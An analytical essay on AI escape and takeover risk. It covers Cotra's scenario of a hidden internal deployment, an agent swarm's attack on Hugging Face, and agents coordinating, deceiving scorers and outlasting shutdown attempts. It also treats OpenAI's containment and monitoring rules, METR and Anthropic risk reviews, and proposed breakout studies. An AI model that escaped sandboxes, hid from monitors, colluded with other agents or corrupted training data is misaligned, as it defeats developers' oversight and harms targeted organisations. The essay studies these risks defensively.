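A model would not need to leave its developer's computers for any step in this sequence. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that internal deployments seem the most likely to lead to a takeover, partly because computing power is much easier to get inside an AI company than outside it. Cotra thought agents might also set up outside deployments, using public models if they could not take their own weights.

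The first step describes what happened accurately, but "half way" is hard to interpret. It compares how far behaviour has moved with how far it would still have to go, and does not mean a 50% chance of takeover. The remaining distance may be much harder to cover, since cheating on a test and gaining lasting control of a company differ in kind as well as in size. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has measured the same events on its own scale for loss of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three recent incidents at Level 2, including one in which a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during AISI's tests. It was written three weeks before METR revealed how many agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, so IST might have rated that case higher later.

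Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Cotra defends such language on the grounds that describing agents as having goals helps predict what they will do, as it does for companies and animals. The later steps require many agents, including ones trained months apart, to keep working towards the same end, but the agents don't need human feelings to do so. July's agents worked towards the same end for several days, and a few of their successors built on their work.

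### Obvious traces and unreliable allies

One objection to the second step is that the July agents were easy to notice. They left tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI quickly shut down the agents that took over some of its research machines on July 19 because they were so conspicuous. Agents in a hidden deployment would have to behave much more carefully for months.

Cotra replies that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people, because they expected an automated scorer to check their work. Cotra thinks that if they had read that people would check it, they would probably have worked just as hard to deceive people. Some of the steps this would require, such as agreeing to keep activity low, seem no more complicated than those they took to coordinate the attack.

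The reply shows that July's traces are poor evidence of how well such agents could hide, but not that the agents would have succeeded. METR's tests in early 2026 are more direct evidence, and the agents in them made obvious mistakes even when trying to avoid attention. But those models were older, and the tests did not involve hundreds of agents sharing what they had learned, so neither case shows what a large and careful group could do.

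The traces a model leaves also matter less if nobody acts on them. Moody describes another incident, in May 2026, in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated one of its administrators. The incident became public only in September, though OpenAI seems to have known about it for months. A company can fix the cause of an incident without telling anyone, but then outsiders can't judge whether the fix was adequate.

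Another objection is that a conspiracy of agents would fall apart, and in July some agents did put their own tasks first. One started a series of experiments in which other agents risked their own runs for the group. It agreed to take its turn, then backed out because it judged the risk to its own score too high. Another promised to help with an experiment and later asked for two more hours on its own task, but it gave in when the agent in charge pressed it. Agents mostly obeyed instructions to wait or stop. The known failures are too scattered to show that coordination usually broke down, and the group achieved a great deal despite them.

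Copies of one model may also cooperate more reliably than people do. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, pointed out that the agents had nearly identical minds and instructions, so if one was willing to join a scheme, most of the others probably would be too. The third step is harder because it depends on recruiting new models, which may have been trained differently and so may be less willing to join. If even one reported the scheme to a person who believed it, the company could start the kind of investigation that METR thought agents could not survive. Cotra answered that hidden agents might corrupt the new models' training data first. That would require much deeper access to the company than starting a few unrecorded copies.

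It is unclear whether July's agents could have started such copies. Cotra says they lacked the permissions during the period METR studied. The July 19 agents may have had them, since they controlled some of OpenAI's research machines, but they soon lost that control.

### Data centres and the off switch

The most capable models depend on large data centres, which people can locate and cut off from power. This is a serious difficulty for an escaped model, because a developer or cloud company that finds it can stop it, and moving a very large model to new hardware is slow and easy to notice. This is one reason to expect that the first models to spread widely on the internet will be small and less dangerous than the best models of the time.

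A company under attack may be unable to shut down the models attacking it, as the Hugging Face case shows. Patel cites Hugging Face's own report, which found that the intruders' programs could restart themselves across 11 machines, so deleting them one at a time would not have been enough. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main groups of machines. Patel says that even this did not stop the agents, and that something at OpenAI eventually did. The models behind the attack were still on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could switch them off. If a model had copies on many owners' machines, no single owner could switch them all off.

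Cotra's argument is meant to avoid the objection about data centres. Hidden agents inside an AI company would run on hardware that the company wants to keep running and would turn off only if it suspected something serious. If the company relied on AI for most of its research and security by then, its staff might have to ask the suspect systems whether anything was wrong. METR's investigators faced a mild version of this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July attack. Cotra says they had no strong protection against the model lying to them.

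So the off switch protects a company as long as it can find out what its agents are doing in a way the agents don't control. Independent records, monitors built on other companies' models, and people who read transcripts themselves would all help. A large AI company could use any of these, so the fourth step is less inevitable than it can sound. But each slows down work that the company has a strong commercial reason to speed up.

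Cotra is unsure when AI will begin to improve itself rapidly, and accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a hidden deployment. But Cotra doubts that taking twice as long would make much difference to whether they caught it. The difference depends on how the chance of discovery changes over time. If a company had a 5% chance of finding the agents each month, the agents would have a 54% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 29% chance of staying hidden for two, so the extra time would help the company a great deal. It would help much less if newer models made the deployment harder to find each month, as the third step assumes.

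There is already some evidence that the fourth step has begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Handing research to AI gives hidden agents, if they exist, more resources but not control of the research.

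The fifth step is the most speculative. It concerns how much governments and armed forces will come to rely on a few companies' models, and security tests and the events of July provide little evidence about that. An army could keep older systems, buy from several suppliers or refuse to let AI control weapons, but Cotra expects competition between countries to discourage such precautions.

### METR's planned second round

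METR tentatively planned to repeat the *Frontier Risk Report* exercise in late 2026, but no second report had appeared by early December. METR's autumn publications cover parts of the question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models, and the review of Anthropic's report covers models from July. Neither reassesses whether agents at several companies could keep a rogue deployment running.

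A second round would test Cotra's forecast that frontier agents would become capable of a lasting hidden deployment by about the end of February 2027. The result may not be clear-cut, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She added that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. For now, METR's judgement that companies could find and remove a large rogue deployment applies to the models of March 2026, which were older than any in the July attack.

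## What test results can justify, and what evidence is still needed

AI companies already make decisions based on how well their models do in tests of dangerous skills. Anthropic cites what its models can't do as one reason to rate their risk as low. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the training of new models, partly because one of them was too good at hacking. Both decisions relied on the assumption that test results predict something about what models can do outside the test, though neither required an estimate of how likely a model is to escape. Few studies have checked that assumption.

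### Inability as a reason for confidence

A company can argue that a model is safe because it can't cause serious harm, because it wouldn't, or because something would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, uses all three arguments. The first of its eight main claims, an inability argument, is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skill to pursue a hidden aim without getting caught. Other claims concern the models' inclinations and Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have a severe hidden misalignment in all settings, so its case for safety depends heavily on the first claim.

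In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

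The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's November review of the risks from automated research used much more non-public data and also found the risk low.

An inability argument has to be renewed for each new model, and the October review came out three months after the period it covers. The margin of safety also seems to be shrinking. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's rating for misalignment had been "very low" in its previous report, and its best task-based tests of automated research are now saturated. A company can no longer use saturated tests to show that its models are limited, even if they still are.

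Solving SandboxEscapeBench does not refute Anthropic's first claim, because an easily detected attack scores as well as a stealthy one. Tests of stealth are more relevant to that claim, but far fewer exist.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI treats a high score as a reason to add safeguards. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two main levels. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The rule for development matters for escape because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

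A model is Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

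On August 7, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical and began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Work involving Astra had to meet the strictest isolation rules, and much of it remained paused until it did. If a monitor reported a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff could not dismiss it as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

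On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It had therefore imposed the strictest rules before it was sure they applied. It is hard to say how much the test results influenced that decision, because OpenAI gives the Hugging Face attack as the other main reason. The extra monitoring from August 7 is the clearest example of a change prompted by evidence of capability.

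The threshold doesn't cover whether Astra would try to break out or could stay free afterwards. OpenAI didn't need to settle those questions to justify a two-week pause, because a breakout by such a model could do far more damage than the delay. Test results can justify a precaution even when they barely change the estimated chance of escape.

### The containment rules of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's development into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to customers. At every stage, the company relies on alignment training, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains how their relative importance changes from stage to stage.

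During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Frontier models train without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox with few permissions, a virtual machine, and controls that cut the whole group of machines off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically alerts the security team and stops the work. Staff can also use a central system to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. If the central system fails, frontier research models stop too.

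Once staff start using a model for their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this access, it tests the model's alignment and how easy the model is to monitor. At this stage, the model's inclinations matter more than its skill at breaking out, because it already has much of the access that a sandbox would deny it.

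The research model that got limited internet access in September was an early test of the new monitoring. The system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI's response was still much faster than in July, when it took more than a week. Most of the delay came after a person had started the review, and a 35-second stop can't shorten the time people take to decide, so the rule on automatic stops should help more. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

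OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be isolated. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, because virtual machines are the stronger barrier that SandboxEscapeBench does not test. But the models were told to attack and had a great deal of computing power, so the result shows nothing about whether a model would do this unasked. The attacks also gave OpenAI the chance to strengthen its defences before training resumed.

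### Schneier's case for defence

Schneier drew the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face attack, that all attempts at control are futile and policy should turn to defence. The measures he rejects include restrictions on who may use a model, export controls, compulsory off switches and pauses in research. Most of them apply in only one country, and most don't affect models that people run on their own machines. He estimates that any technical lead US companies have is only a few months. The Czech company Aisle used a smaller model and better supporting software to reproduce Claude Mythos's success at finding flaws, and anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivals the American ones.

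Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models refused to help because of their limits on security work, so the company used a Chinese model. Schneier therefore wants the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced hacking skills.

This is a strong argument against relying on access restrictions to stop criminals, but a much weaker one against a developer's efforts to contain its own agents. OpenAI can disconnect its training systems from the internet without an international agreement, and doing so would have made the July attack much harder. Schneier is right that such measures offer no protection from agents at less careful companies. In August, Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* listed Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, among the developers whose agents had broken out of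 containment.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. It urges governments to get advanced AI to defenders before attackers can easily obtain the same capabilities, and it also supports slowing the most advanced development. OpenAI would profit from selling AI to defenders, but its proposal, like Schneier's, depends on how long the best models will stay ahead of those that anyone can download. Schneier also claims that "lots of models could have done the same thing" as OpenAI's, which is plausible but untested.

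### Why the incidents cannot settle the question

The incidents of 2026 do not by themselves show that rising scores led to breakouts. Scores rose before the incidents, but, among other changes, companies also ran many more agents. If the chance of a breakout stayed at 1 in 10,000 per run, a developer that went from 1,000 runs to 50,000 would see its expected number of breakouts rise from 0.1 to 5, even if its models had not improved.

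The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also happened under unusual conditions. The models had reduced safeguards and either an open internet connection or a barrier with an undiscovered flaw. Nobody has published comparable figures for the same models with full safeguards or in a well-sealed environment, so we can't tell from these incidents how much was due to the models' skill and how much to the conditions.

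Breakouts do not always require much skill. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that the company's agents had broken out in 2019, long before today's models. In one case, an agent got past a badly configured firewall and began scanning systems outside the home network where it was running. Antani accused the big AI companies of "fear-mongering". The 2019 case supports the view that bad set-ups cause breakouts, but it doesn't show that today's models are no better at breaking out.

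It also shows that the public record is incomplete, since a case from 2019 did not reach the press until 2026. People mostly hear about failures, and they hear about only some of those. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such a list shows that agents sometimes behave this way, but it can't be used to calculate how often they do.

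Even when a developer counts its runs, the incident rate depends on which runs it includes. The three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's tests, Anthropic counts unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs, or about 1 in 5. The first figure includes many runs in which Claude probably had no reason to access a real system. If only 60 of those 141,006 runs had offered a realistic opportunity for an incident, the rate among those 60 would have been 1 in 10.

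### Four studies that would help

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use, but OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational". A safety case that relied on challenge scores would need evidence that the scores predict breakouts, which four kinds of study could provide.

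| Study | Result that would support the link | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare challenge scores with breakout rates across many models in one environment | Models with higher scores break out more often, even among models of similar general ability | Scores do not predict which models break out |
| Put one model in weak and hardened environments | The model still breaks out of the hardened ones at a meaningful rate | Breakouts nearly disappear once the known weaknesses are gone |
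| Add active defenders to a cyber range | Models that do well without defenders still often succeed against them | Defenders stop nearly every attack, whatever the model's score |
| Observe unprompted behaviour in settings the model takes for real | More skilled models break out more often while pursuing ordinary tasks | Skilled models stop at the barrier or report it |

To test whether security challenge scores predict breakouts, researchers should run many models in the same environment, with the same barrier, instructions, token budget, safeguards and number of runs. They would also need challenges hard enough that the models don't all score near the maximum. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so a correlation between scores and breakouts might reflect general ability. Comparing models with similar general ability but different hacking skill would help separate the effects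 of the two.

Comparing the two rankings would require more than a handful of models. With eight models, the correlation between the rankings would have to be about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 models, about 0.45 would be enough. Each model also needs many runs. The five models that took no unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests averaged about nine runs each. A model that takes such actions in 28% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of taking none in nine runs. To rule out a breakout rate above 1% with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300 runs without a breakout. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

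This study would test the first two premises if the researchers told the models to break out. If they gave the models a different task, the study would test skill and inclination together. Researchers should run both versions, because a model might rank high on one and low on the other.

Researchers should also test the same model in weak and hardened environments, preferably changing one feature at a time. If they repaired a flaw, removed a shared service and switched on monitoring together, they would learn that the changes worked but not which one mattered. They should run each environment with the model's safeguards on and off, which would give results for the combinations missing from the 2026 record.

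OpenAI's attacks on its own training systems show that its agents could get out of some hardened environments, but a proper comparison would require OpenAI to publish the number of attempts and the success rate in each environment, before and after repairs. If breakouts became rare after repairs, that would suggest the earlier ones depended on the set-up. It would be stronger evidence that the skill carries over to real barriers if agents kept finding new routes at a similar rate.

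**Ranges with active defenders.** In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defenders both secured the network and responded to attacks. A better design would give every group the same secured network and vary only the response, with no defenders, automated defenders, or people with automated tools. The test should include long periods of ordinary activity, and the defenders should not know when an attack will come. Otherwise they could do well by treating everything as an attack, which no company could do in practice.

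Researchers should record both whether an attack succeeds and when defenders notice it. The fastest successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range took more than five hours, so a team that noticed the attack in the first hour and acted promptly would have had time to stop it. If faster models shorten attacks more than better tools shorten responses, attackers could succeed against defenders much more often without either side changing its methods.

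**Behaviour when the model thinks the situation is real.** The first three studies can all use models instructed to attack. Testing the third premise requires a study in which the model has an ordinary task and a barrier happens to block the easiest way to finish it. Some tasks should be possible by permitted means and others impossible, because OpenAI's agents seemed most persistent on tasks that nobody had solved. The researchers would count how often models stop, report the problem or try to get past the barrier.

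Such a setting is hard to make convincing. In a March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said this problem was its main disagreement with the company, because the models might have behaved better in alignment tests when they suspected they were being tested. The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2's low rate of leaving its sandbox. Researchers could vary how realistic the setting looks and measure the model's suspicion without relying on what it writes. Good behaviour would be reassuring if it persisted in the runs where the model was least suspicious.

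Researchers can also make tests more realistic by using records of real work. OpenAI already replays its staff's sessions with Codex, its coding tool, to see how a new model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞. But researchers can't let a model attack real organisations in an experiment, so they must make a sealed setting look open. If models get better at noticing the difference, researchers will learn less from these tests.

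### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

Studies take time, but developers already have records of enormous numbers of runs. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would check which safeguards were active, run the models again in similar situations and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would help explain the failures, but estimating how often they occur also requires information about runs without failures.

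A useful incident report would give the number of runs the developer searched and the number in which the model had a realistic chance to break out. It would give both numbers by model, safeguards, type of task and internet access, and distinguish runs in which the model tried and failed from those in which it never tried. If the model never tried to get out, a thousand uneventful runs in a sealed environment are evidence about its inclination to escape but not good evidence about the barrier.

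Anthropic has come closest to this with its wide search for further incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of roughly 481 million records for Claude to review, and that the search found the four known incidents again. The records include many kinds of work unrelated to hacking, so their total can't be used as the number of opportunities. Finding the four known incidents also doesn't show how many unknown ones the search would miss. Anthropic could estimate that by adding invented incidents to the records and counting how many the search finds.

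OpenAI now investigates breaches of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm, and it discloses them when it considers that possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure. This should reveal more near misses, but the number of reported incidents could rise even if the rate of breakouts fell. Outsiders would need to know the number of runs behind each report to tell whether the rate had changed.
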